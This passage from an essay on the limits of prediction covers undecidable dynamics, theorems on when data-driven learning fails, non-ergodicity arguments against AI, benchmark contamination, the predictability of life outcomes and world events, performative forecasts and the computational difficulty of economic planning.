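Suppose the symbols to the left of the control unit, reading outwards, are 5 and 8, and those to the right are 3, 7 and 2. They can be written as two coordinates, 0.58 and 0.372. If the unit moves one place to the right, the 3 passes from the right-hand part of the tape to the left-hand part, and the coordinates become 0.358 and 0.72. The first is (0.58 + 3)/10 and the second is 10 × 0.372 − 3. Moving along the tape therefore squeezes one coordinate by a factor of ten and stretches the other by the same factor. (Moore used binary digits, so his factor was two.)

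Changing a symbol next to the control unit moves the point by a fixed amount. The unit's internal state also fits into a few digits. Since each step depends on only a few symbols, the machine can be described by a finite list of rules. Each rule stretches, squeezes and moves one block of a square.

To turn these rules into physics, Moore imagined a particle that flies up through the square. The point where it crosses gives the two coordinates. Curved mirrors then stretch one direction, squeeze the other and send the particle back through the square from below, at the point that represents the next step. The machine halts when the particle crosses a certain block. A general method for determining whether the particle will ever reach that block would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, so no such method exists, even for someone who knows the starting position exactly. Moore showed that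 the same is true of almost every question about the particle's long-run behaviour, including whether its path repeats and whether its motion is chaotic.

This differs from ordinary chaos. In Moore's standard example of chaos, each step only shifts the digits by one place, so someone who knew all the starting digits could find the state after a thousand steps by looking up the thousandth digit and those near it. There is no comparable shortcut for Moore's particle, even for someone who knows all its digits.

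*Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) notes that Moore only outlined how to build the particle's surroundings. But his result about repeatedly applying stretching rules is a theorem, and researchers have since found others like it. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes a 2015 proof that no general method can determine from a material's description whether it has an energy gap, a minimum energy needed to excite it. A 2021 result shows the same for whether a current will ever carry a floating object to a given region. According to *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024), every system that can simulate a universal Turing machine has paths whose long-term behaviour is undecidable.

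All these constructions require something infinite. Moore's requires infinite precision in the particle's position, and *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that a precision of 2⁻ⁿ corresponds to roughly *n* cells of tape. If the square is a metre wide and the position is meaningful only down to the width of an atom, each coordinate has about 33 bits, which gives 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, distinguishable positions. A particle that moves among them by fixed rules must eventually reach the block or repeat a position, so a long enough simulation would show whether it ever reaches the block. The question is therefore decidable for a real particle, but at a billion steps per second the simulation could take over 2,000 years.

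Researchers disagree about how much undecidability matters. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore thinks it is solipsistic to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite, and other physicists add that ocean models have to treat water as infinitely divisible. Wolpert's view seems closer to the truth for forecasting, because forecasters usually want to know what will happen by some date, and they can work that out for a known system by simulating it. Undecidability matters more to someone who needs a guarantee that something will never happen, though an engineer in that position can often choose a design simple enough to check.

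### Systems that defeat every learning method

Moore assumed that the rules of motion are known, but a modeller more often has to learn them from data. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024), first posted as a preprint and then published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, proves a theorem about such learning. The theorem is more specific than the University of Cambridge's announcement that researchers there and in Santa Barbara had found problems that the most powerful AI can't reliably solve, however much data it gets.

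It concerns systems in which an unknown rule *F* turns each state *x* into the next state *F*(*x*). A researcher can observe *F* at as many points as they like, with any accuracy they like. The aim is to learn the system's spectrum, which is roughly the set of rates at which its measurable quantities grow, fade or oscillate. If some quantity halves at every step, then 0.5 is in the spectrum. Formally, a number λ is in the spectrum if for every ε > 0 there is a measurement *g* of size 1 such that *g*(*F*(*x*)) differs from λ*g*(*x*) by at most ε on average. (Mathematicians call this the approximate point spectrum of the Koopman operator, which turns each measurement into its value one step later.)

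Colbrook and colleagues considered all continuous, reversible rules that move the points of a disc without changing areas. They proved that no sequence of algorithms that uses more and more data converges to the correct spectrum for every such rule. No randomised algorithm can guarantee more than a 50 per cent chance of converging for every rule in the class. The same holds for smooth, reversible rules on a line segment, even if they don't preserve lengths.

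The proof for the disc uses a half-turn. Turning the disc by 180 degrees twice returns every point to its place, so the spectrum contains only 1 and −1. Colbrook and colleagues showed that a distorted half-turn, with the same spectrum, can send any finite list of points in a ring to almost any list of destinations in that ring. A finite set of observations from a more complicated rule may therefore fit a distorted half-turn too. To make a given algorithm fail, they wait until its answer is close to correct, then change the rule in a region the algorithm hasn't sampled yet, so that a very different answer becomes correct. They repeat this in smaller and smaller regions, and the successive rules converge to a single rule for which the algorithm keeps switching between answers.

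The disguise works only because *F* may vary arbitrarily sharply between neighbouring points. If the researcher knows a limit on how sharply it varies, and the system preserves areas (or volumes), an algorithm from Colbrook and colleagues converges, with a bound on its error at every stage. The algorithm doesn't require the system to be ergodic, a property that Landgrebe and Smith consider essential for learning.

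Even without this knowledge, researchers can learn the spectrum by increasing several things in the right order, such as first the number of observations *M* and then the number of measured quantities *N*. The order matters because it can change the limit. For example, the fraction *M*/(*M* + *N*) approaches 1 if *M* grows while *N* stays fixed, but remains ½ if *M* and *N* stay equal as they grow. Colbrook and colleagues proved that no rule for how fast *N* should grow with *M* works for every system. In practice, more data may well improve the result, but the data alone won't always show when there is enough.

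The theorem guarantees that every algorithm fails on at least one system in the class. Colbrook and colleagues deny that these failures are rare curiosities, since mathematicians and physicists study such classes widely, but the proof doesn't show how many natural systems cause them. The theorem also concerns the whole spectrum, which a modeller who only wants to forecast next month may not need.

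### When the future differs from the record

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that more computing wouldn't help because nobody can get the models it would run. They consider the objection that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough quantum computer could simulate it. They reply that this would require the brain's equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They also accept that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but note that this theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. Both replies are right, since a faster computer doesn't supply missing measurements.

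The formal part of their argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in a single run equals the average over all possible runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process, taken from Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent per round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original wealth, a loss of about 5 per cent per round.

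After two rounds, a player who started with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14 per cent of players are ahead, because getting ahead takes at least 56 wins. Someone who used the average over all players to predict their own future would be badly wrong.

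Training reduces a machine learning model's average error on past examples. The usual guarantee that the model will do equally well on new examples assumes that both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so new examples always come from a different distribution, and a model's accuracy on past examples doesn't guarantee its accuracy on new ones.

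But a process can be non-ergodic without its distribution ever changing. The gamble has the same two factors and the same odds in every round, and the figures above follow from those rules. Or suppose someone draws a coin at random from a bag of two, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time, and tosses it forever. The average over both coins is 50 per cent heads, but every run settles near 90 or 10 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. It is still easy to predict, because three heads in a row make the odds 729 to 1 that it is the first coin. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the gamble is too simple to show that real complex systems can be modelled, so it can't show that modelling them is impossible either.

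If the distribution changes, the harm depends on how much. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 per cent of familiar cases, and one new case in ten is unfamiliar. Even if the model gets every unfamiliar case wrong, its total error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 per cent, which may be acceptable. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee is lost, because past data alone can't show what share of future cases will be unfamiliar, but many models work without a guarantee.

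Arctic sea ice has been shrinking for decades, so it offers a real-world test of modeling a changing system. Colbrook and colleagues used satellite records to forecast which areas would be open water from 2012 to 2020. Beyond one month ahead, their method was more accurate than both IceNet, a deep-learning model, and SEAS5, a leading physics-based model. It trained on a laptop in under a second, while IceNet needed more than a day on a graphics processor. The method could learn the ice's trend and yearly cycle, so this success doesn't carry over to sudden changes of a new kind. But it shows that a changing system can be modeled usefully, and that a better method can help more than additional computing power.

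Landgrebe and Smith can accept results like this, because they allow models that are partial, approximate and useful for limited purposes. But they deny that anyone can model the total behaviour of a complex system such as the brain. Most users of a model need much less than that. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that people respond well to new, non-ergodic situations without preparation. If so, some physical systems can cope with novelty despite non-ergodicity, and the case against machines has to rest on the separate claim that no machine could work the way people do.

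### Benchmarks and problems nobody had solved

Landgrebe and Smith think the rising benchmark scores that many people would cite against them are poor evidence, partly because the questions and answers in these standard tests of AI systems often end up in the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI's audit found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On a newer, harder test with code that wasn't public, leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified.

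The same audit found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith also count this against the benchmark, but rejecting correct solutions makes a model's score too low. They concede that a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is absent, but they predict that machines tested on new, held-out material will fail on text unlike anything in their training data.

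Open mathematical problems are a good test of that prediction, because nobody has found a proof that a model could memorise from its training data. In October 2026, a few weeks after Landgrebe and Smith's paper, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, the company Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, also with a check in Lean.

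Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a workplace. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to their concern. It measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

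The model failed on more than half of the projects, and developers could still tune their systems to projects like these. The index also doesn't test whether an agent can keep up with a changing job for years. So Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine will ever match human intelligence in general remains open. But these results count strongly against the idea that high scores mostly reflect leaked answers, and against any version of the non-ergodicity argument that implies machines can't do useful work on problems they haven't seen.

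### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

| Obstacle | What more computing buys | What would help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Too many joint states to list | Ten more two-state parts for each thousandfold increase in speed | Evidence about which parts interact, and a method that uses it |
| No short cut through the steps | Longer simulations, and more of them | A coarser target that follows a simpler rule |
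| An undecidable question about the long run | Answers up to a fixed number of steps | A deadline for the question, or a design simple enough to check |
| No learning method that works for every system | Better estimates, but no general sign of when to stop | Knowledge of how sharply the system can vary and what it preserves |
| Future cases unlike past ones | Faster retraining, but no information about the new cases | Recent data, a model of what is causing the change, and decisions that are easy to reverse |

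## Testing models of people, who react to being modelled

Unlike storms, people can react to forecasts about them. Drivers who read that a road will be jammed, for example, may take another one. Modellers often blame such reactions when their predictions about people fail. We can better judge whether that is fair if we know how well anyone can predict people who never see the forecast.

### Predicting a teenager's grades

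The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used data from a long-running study of American children born around the year 2000. The 160 teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine, and used them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, the family's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. The teams saw these outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the other half.

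The organisers scored each set of predictions by

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Xu and colleagues report best scores of about 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes. If guessing the average is typically off by 0.7 grade points, a prediction that scores 0.19 is still typically off by 0.7 × √0.81 = 0.63 points.

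The best predictions were also only slightly better than those of a model with four variables chosen by an expert. These were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them hardly helped.

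A model with a low *R*² can still give useful information about rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the score is hard to compare across the challenge's yes-or-no outcomes, because some were much rarer than others. Only 6 per cent of families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a model correctly gives half of all families a risk of 10 per cent and the other half a risk of 2 per cent. Its *R*² is only about 0.03, but a charity that can help half of the families would reach five-sixths of those facing eviction if it chose the higher-risk half, compared with half if it chose at random. So the challenge showed that the teams couldn't say what would happen to a particular family, but some uses of a model don't require that.

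### What the failure shows

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people with identical records. Learning error is the squared difference between the prediction and the average outcome of those people. Suppose half of the children with a certain record get a grade average of 2.0 and half get 3.0. The best prediction is 2.5, which leaves an irreducible error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 adds a learning error of 0.04.

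To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, many with a child whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. One girl's father had died after the last predictors were recorded. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, which no survey question covered. The interviews don't show how much of the total error such events explain, since it is easy to find a striking event in someone's life after learning that a prediction failed. Lundberg and colleagues partly guarded against this by having someone who didn't know the child's grades lead each interview.

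Adding records on more families reduces only the learning error. Adding more variables reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the model has more parameters to estimate from the same number of families. A linear model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters, and the challenge had 2,121 training cases.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that any of this error can be called irreducible only relative to the records used. If researchers start asking about neighbours, some of the error that was irreducible becomes predictable. If they measured everything relevant perfectly and found the right model, only pure chance would remain. Nobody can tell how close we are to that point, so a poor score in 2020 is not evidence of a permanent limit.

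Lundberg and colleagues can accept this, because they also say that changing the task can reduce irreducible error. The main difference between the two papers is that Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be the norm for predictions from long-running surveys, while Yan and Rahal think that new kinds of data and AI are beginning to allow high accuracy. One of their examples is *Large language models predict cognition and education*, which reports that language models reading childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognition and education about as well as expert assessments or better.

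### Newer data and larger models

Most results from 2026 are less encouraging. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, reused the Fragile Families data to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62), but the median gain over a one-variable model was 0.01. Even for height, a model that used just the child's sex and height at age nine did about as well as the best of the thousands of models. They used standard methods and left open whether newer ones, such as models already trained on many other tables of data, would do better.

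A Dutch competition tested whether the problem was too few people or outdated methods. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used government registers covering about 6 million people. Others used a survey that also asked people about their plans, but had known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

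The competition used the F1 score, which combines precision (*p*), the share of people predicted to have a child who then had one, and recall (*r*), the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. The score is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). The best survey model had a precision of 91 per cent and a recall of 66 per cent, so it scored 0.76, while the best register model scored 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 score easier to get, but the survey model also had the smaller squared error when both models predicted the same people.

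Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. A model based on that question alone scored 0.64. Economists following Friedrich Hayek would call people's plans a form of dispersed knowledge. The registers lacked this question, and their huge size didn't make up for it. When Sivak and colleagues cut the register model's training data from 4 million people to about the size of the survey, its score fell only from 0.59 to 0.50. A fine-tuned language model and another neural network trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57, slightly less than the winning ensemble of decision trees.

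Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much chance limits the score. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were known, and left conception, miscarriage and failed contraception to chance. Even a model with perfect information about everything else would have scored only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey sample, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Yan and Rahal could reply that better biology might predict some of this "chance", and Sivak and colleagues agree. But they also point out that their simulation leaves out chance events in people's jobs, health and relationships, so the real limit could be lower.

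Models trained specifically on human behaviour have made progress, but the gains carry over poorly to new areas. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces a model called Chiron. Across 25 areas of behaviour, its mean accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.43 for GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model. In four areas absent from its training for prediction, Chiron scored 0.39 and GPT-6 Sol 0.37, so Chiron's lead shrank by about four-fifths.

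These results support Lundberg and colleagues' expectation about current data. They don't refute Yan and Rahal, because one well-chosen question improved the predictions more than millions of extra records did. Modellers who want to predict individual lives better should therefore look for missing information before collecting more cases.

### Forecasting world events

AI systems have improved much faster at forecasting events such as elections and economic releases. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 lead is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals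 still beat every individual program.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. (Superforecasters are people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison used superforecasters' predictions from 2024, made largely alone and with little updating. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the old human baseline grows less reliable over time. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this weakness, because its professionals forecast the same questions as the AI models each season.

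Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A pseudonymous writer, Dominus (2026), checked this on the ForecastBench questions that come with a market price. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number tested. The superforecasters' median forecast was among those tested, so the humans didn't show skill beyond the market's either.

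A tie between AI and skilled human forecasters doesn't show how predictable the events are. If both give a 60 per cent chance to an event that later happens, they get the same score, though neither knew it would happen. Progress in these tournaments is therefore compatible with the poor results on individual lives, where researchers compared the predictions with actual outcomes instead of with human forecasts.

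Most tournament questions are also about what will happen, whereas policymakers often want to know what would happen if they did something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists as an open question whether AI forecasters are also good at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Economists made a famous mistake by treating the two kinds of question as the same.

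### When a policy changes the pattern

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. American prices followed a similar pattern in the 1960s. Between 1961 and 1969, inflation rose from about 1 to 5.5 per cent a year, while unemployment fell from 6.7 to 3.5 per cent. It looked as if a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But in 1975 inflation was about 9 per cent and unemployment 8.5 per cent.

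Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already explained in the late 1960s why the pattern might break down. If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed on wages, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms earn, and firms hire more. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they ask for higher wages, and firms lose this reason to hire.

Suppose the unemployment rate is

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

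and people have long expected inflation of 2 per cent. In years when inflation happens to be 0, 2 or 4 per cent, unemployment is 6, 5 or 4 per cent. An economist who fits a line to these years gets 6 − 0.5 × inflation, with no error at all. The government now aims for 6 per cent inflation, because the line predicts 3 per cent unemployment. In the first year that is what happens. But when people come to expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment goes back to 5 per cent, and the country is left with the higher inflation.

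Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this was a general problem with the economic models of the time. Their equations summarised how people had behaved under past policies, but people change their behaviour when policy changes. This argument is now called the Lucas critique. Expected inflation was always 2 per cent in the old period, so more records from that period wouldn't have helped the economist in the example find out what happens when it changes.

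The true equation in the example is still a reductionist model. It has two interacting parts, and the economist had left one of them out. Lucas proposed modelling people's aims and how they form expectations, then working out how they would respond to a new policy. That is much harder than fitting a line, since economists disagree about how people form expectations. Other economists, notably Christopher Sims, replied that most policy changes are small and familiar, so the old patterns often still hold. The 1970s weren't a clean test of the critique, because a jump in oil prices also raised both inflation and unemployment.

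### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change people's behaviour even if no policy changes. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, gives a general mathematical account of such cases, in which the model in use partly determines the data the modeller will see next. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that result from its own use, so refitting it to those data leaves it unchanged.

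For example, suppose the organisers of a town fair publish a forecast of attendance, and the number who come, in thousands, is

10 + *b* × (published forecast).

After every fair, they publish the latest attendance as the next forecast. If people like crowds, *b* might be 0.5. With attendance in thousands, a first forecast of 10 then brings 15, a forecast of 15 brings 17.5, and a forecast of 17.5 brings 18.75. The forecasts approach 20, which is stable because a forecast of 20 brings 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

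If people avoid crowds, *b* might be −1.2. A forecast of 5 then leads to an attendance of 4. The organisers use that figure as their next forecast, which leads to an attendance of 5.2, and repeating this gives 3.8, 5.5, 3.4 and 5.9. Each swing is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so the forecasts get worse even though they always use the latest data. The swings keep growing until the straight-line rule breaks down, which must happen before attendance becomes negative.

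Refitting converges in this example if *b* is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general condition. Suppose changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε. If the error measure is smooth and curves upwards, so that it has a single lowest point, repeated refitting converges when ε is less than γ/β. Here γ measures the least curvature of the error, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. For squared error and a single published number, γ/β is 1 and ε is the size of *b*.

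Smaller corrections can stop the swings. Suppose the organisers with *b* = −1.2 move the forecast only halfway towards the latest attendance. A forecast of 5 brings an attendance of 4, so they next publish 4.5. This brings 4.6, so they publish 4.55, which brings 4.54.

A stable forecast can also mislead people. With *b* = 0.5, a forecast of 20 is right every year, and the organisers may conclude that 20,000 people want to come to the fair. They would see the same record if 20,000 people came whatever the forecast was. The organisers can distinguish these cases only by publishing a different forecast. A forecast of 16 would bring 18,000 people if *b* = 0.5, but 20,000 if the forecast had no effect on attendance.

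People may also react to what a model measures. If a bank rewards applicants for having several accounts, some will open accounts they don't need, and the number of accounts will become a worse sign of reliability, in line with Goodhart's law.

### How a published forecast can be right

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can take the reaction into account and still forecast correctly. At the fair, the organisers need a number *f* for which 10 + *bf* = *f*, so *f* = 10/(1 − *b*). For *b* = −1.2, this is about 4.55. If the organisers publish this number, it comes true, even though refitting from a first forecast of 5 gives forecasts further and further from it.

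Their general argument requires the outcome to stay within bounds and to respond to the forecast without jumps. Herbert Simon used the same reasoning about election forecasts in the same year. Suppose a newspaper predicts a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters react by joining the winning side or supporting the underdog. If the paper predicts 0 per cent, the actual share can't be lower than the forecast. If it predicts 100 per cent, the actual share can't be higher. As the forecast moves from 0 to 100, the difference between the actual share and the forecast therefore goes from zero or more to zero or less. If it changes without jumps, it must be exactly zero somewhere, and a forecast at that point is correct. (For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.)

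If attendance jumps in response to a small change in the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if 8,000 people come to the fair whenever the forecast is 5,000 or less, and only 2,000 come whenever it is higher, every forecast is wrong. Large crowds usually respond less abruptly, because people differ in how much crowding they will put up with.

More than one forecast can also be correct. If depositors withdraw their money only when they expect most others to, either a forecast that nobody will withdraw or a forecast that everybody will can come true. Whoever publishes the forecast then helps to choose the outcome, and can't use accuracy to decide which forecast is better for the depositors.

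So correct public forecasts are possible in principle even when people react to them. In practice, the forecaster has to know how people will react, and that can change. *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems* (Polhill, Hare and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is a bigger obstacle than complexity itself, and that prediction is futile beyond the very short term when a social system keeps producing new rules and new kinds of participants. For example, the organisers' value of *b* may become useless if someone launches an app that shows how crowded the fair is in real time.

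This argument is convincing for a forecast of city life in 30 years, but it matters less for a forecast of next month's fair. It rests on thought experiments, which can't show how often such changes happen in a particular system. A modeller can get some idea by checking how long earlier estimates of people's reactions stayed accurate.

### Testing before and after people use the model

A modeller should hold out later periods instead of a random sample. If the economist in the inflation example had tested the line on random years from the old period, it would have passed perfectly. In real American data, a straight line through the figures for 1961 and 1969 predicts an unemployment rate of about 1 per cent for 1975, when the actual rate was 8.5 per cent. Cantrell and colleagues warn that their own scores may be optimistic because all their outcomes came from one group of children at the same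 age. Even a later period is a weak test if policy stayed the same throughout. Where possible, the held-out data should include a policy change like the one under consideration.

The model also needs a simple baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The best survey model of Dutch births scored three times as high as a model using basic facts such as age, partnership and existing children, but only 19 per cent higher than one using people's stated intentions. The fairest baseline is the best simple rule that users could apply without the model, such as using last year's value, asking people directly or checking a market price. If the model barely beats that rule, the extra complexity may not be justified.

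The third check is to test the model again after people have started to use it. Suppose a model gives each of 200 families a 30 per cent risk of a crisis within a year if nobody helps them. A welfare agency visits all of them, and 15 per cent have a crisis. The predicted risk now appears to have been twice the true risk. If the agency refits the model to the new records, the predicted risk falls to 15 per cent. The agency may then stop the visits, and the rate would go back up to 30 per cent.

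If the agency has only enough staff to visit 100 of the families, it can choose them by lottery. Suppose 15 of the visited families and 30 of the others then have a crisis. Then the original forecast was right about families without help, and the visits halved the risk. When withholding help would be wrong, the agency can compare different kinds of help, or start the visits at different times in different districts.

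Such a test measures both the accuracy of the model and the benefit of the visits, which is usually what the agency cares about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites theoretical work by Perdomo showing that when resources are very scarce, adding more typically does more good than targeting the existing ones better. An agency that can visit only a few of the families at risk may therefore gain more from hiring another social worker than from improving its model.

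## Judging whether computers could plan an economy

A central planner would have to decide what every farm and factory in a country makes, and from which materials, whereas an agency that sends social workers to 100 families needs to know only about those families. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could plan an economy well, including whether computation can replace knowledge that is spread through a society.

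Kiesling's *AI and Economic Calculation* traces the socialist calculation debate to Vienna after the First World War. Otto Neurath argued that wartime planning had shown a government could run a whole economy, even without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that machines and materials would have no prices if nobody could own and trade them, so planners couldn't tell which of many workable ways to make something was worth its cost.

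Critics of planning have since made three objections that are easy to confuse. The first is that a planner has too many equations to solve. The second is that much of the necessary knowledge is local, hard to put into words, or doesn't exist until somebody acts. The third is that people don't agree on what the plan should maximise.

### A plan for one workshop

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed in 1939 how to state the planner's problem mathematically. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, writes it as a linear programme: choose the outputs *y* that maximise

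*v* · *y*, subject to *Cy* ≤ *x*.

Here *v* lists the value of each product, *x* lists the available resources, and *C* records how much of each resource one unit of each product uses.

Suppose a workshop has 100 lengths of cloth and 150 hours of sewing time. A jacket takes one length and two hours, and a blanket takes one length and one hour. The planner values a jacket at 3 points and a blanket at 2. Making only jackets gives 75 jackets and 225 points, and making only blankets gives 100 blankets and 200 points. The best plan is to make 50 of each, which gives 250 points.

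The solution also gives each input a price. With one more hour, the workshop could make a jacket instead of a blanket and gain 1 point, so an hour has a shadow price of 1. An extra length of cloth is also worth 1 point. At these prices, the inputs for a jacket are worth 1 + 2 = 3 points and those for a blanket 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the products themselves. A cushion worth 2.3 points that takes one length of cloth and an hour and a half would use inputs worth 2.5, so a manager who knew only the two prices could reject it without seeing the rest of the plan.

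*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) reviews the general result that no small change can improve a plan if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. A central optimiser and many profit-seeking agents can therefore arrive at the same plan. This answers part of Mises's objection, because the calculation produces prices for machines and materials that nobody trades, although somebody must first supply *v*, *C* and *x*.

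### Too many equations

In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when a good ran short and lowering it when there was a surplus. Three decades later, in *The Computer and the Market*, Lange thought trial and error was unnecessary because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the preelectronic age". He conceded that some economic problems might be too big for any computer, and that planners would have to check the computer's forecasts against the actual market for consumer goods.

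Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out how many variables a plan for the Soviet economy would need. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and commercial software in 2012 could solve a linear programme with that many variables in a few minutes. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same coat in two places as two products. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables.

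The best guarantee that Shalizi could cite for the number of steps was proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε),

where *n* is the number of variables, *m* the number of constraints and ε the error the planner will accept. If constraints multiply as fast as variables, the work grows as *n*^3.5. A thousandfold increase in *n* then means 1,000^3.5, or about 3 × 10¹⁰, times as much work. If the smaller problem takes one second, the larger one takes a thousand years.

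Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because the computing time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Allowing an error of 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent only halves the time. Computing only the prices and letting firms do the rest does not help either, since no known method finds the prices faster than the full plan can be computed.

Splitting the problem would make it much faster to solve. If the thousand places were independent, a computer could solve a thousand one-second problems in 17 minutes. But places do affect one another, if only because they compete for workers. A planner could look for nearly decomposable groups, but Shalizi points out that finding them is itself a hard computation. A planner who ignored the weaker links and gave each group its own computer would create something much like separate firms, which would then have to coordinate.

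The thousand-year figure is an upper limit for arbitrary linear programmes, and it would fall to one year if the exponent were 2.5 instead of 3.5. Economic problems might also have special structure that makes them easier to solve, though Shalizi saw no good reason to expect it.

### Adding up a plan and choosing one

Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), in *Against Hayek*, argue that planning is already easy because each product needs only a tiny fraction of all the others as direct inputs. In their example, people want 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread. Mining that coal takes 2,000 tons of iron and another 4,000 tons of coal, and the bread takes 1,500 tons of corn and 500 tons of coal. Making the iron and the extra coal requires more iron and coal, so the program repeats the calculation. The corrections get smaller each time, and after 20 rounds the totals settle at 3,708 tons of iron,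 34,896 of coal and 1,667 of corn. A cheap computer from 2004 did this for a million products, with 60 inputs each, in 68 seconds.

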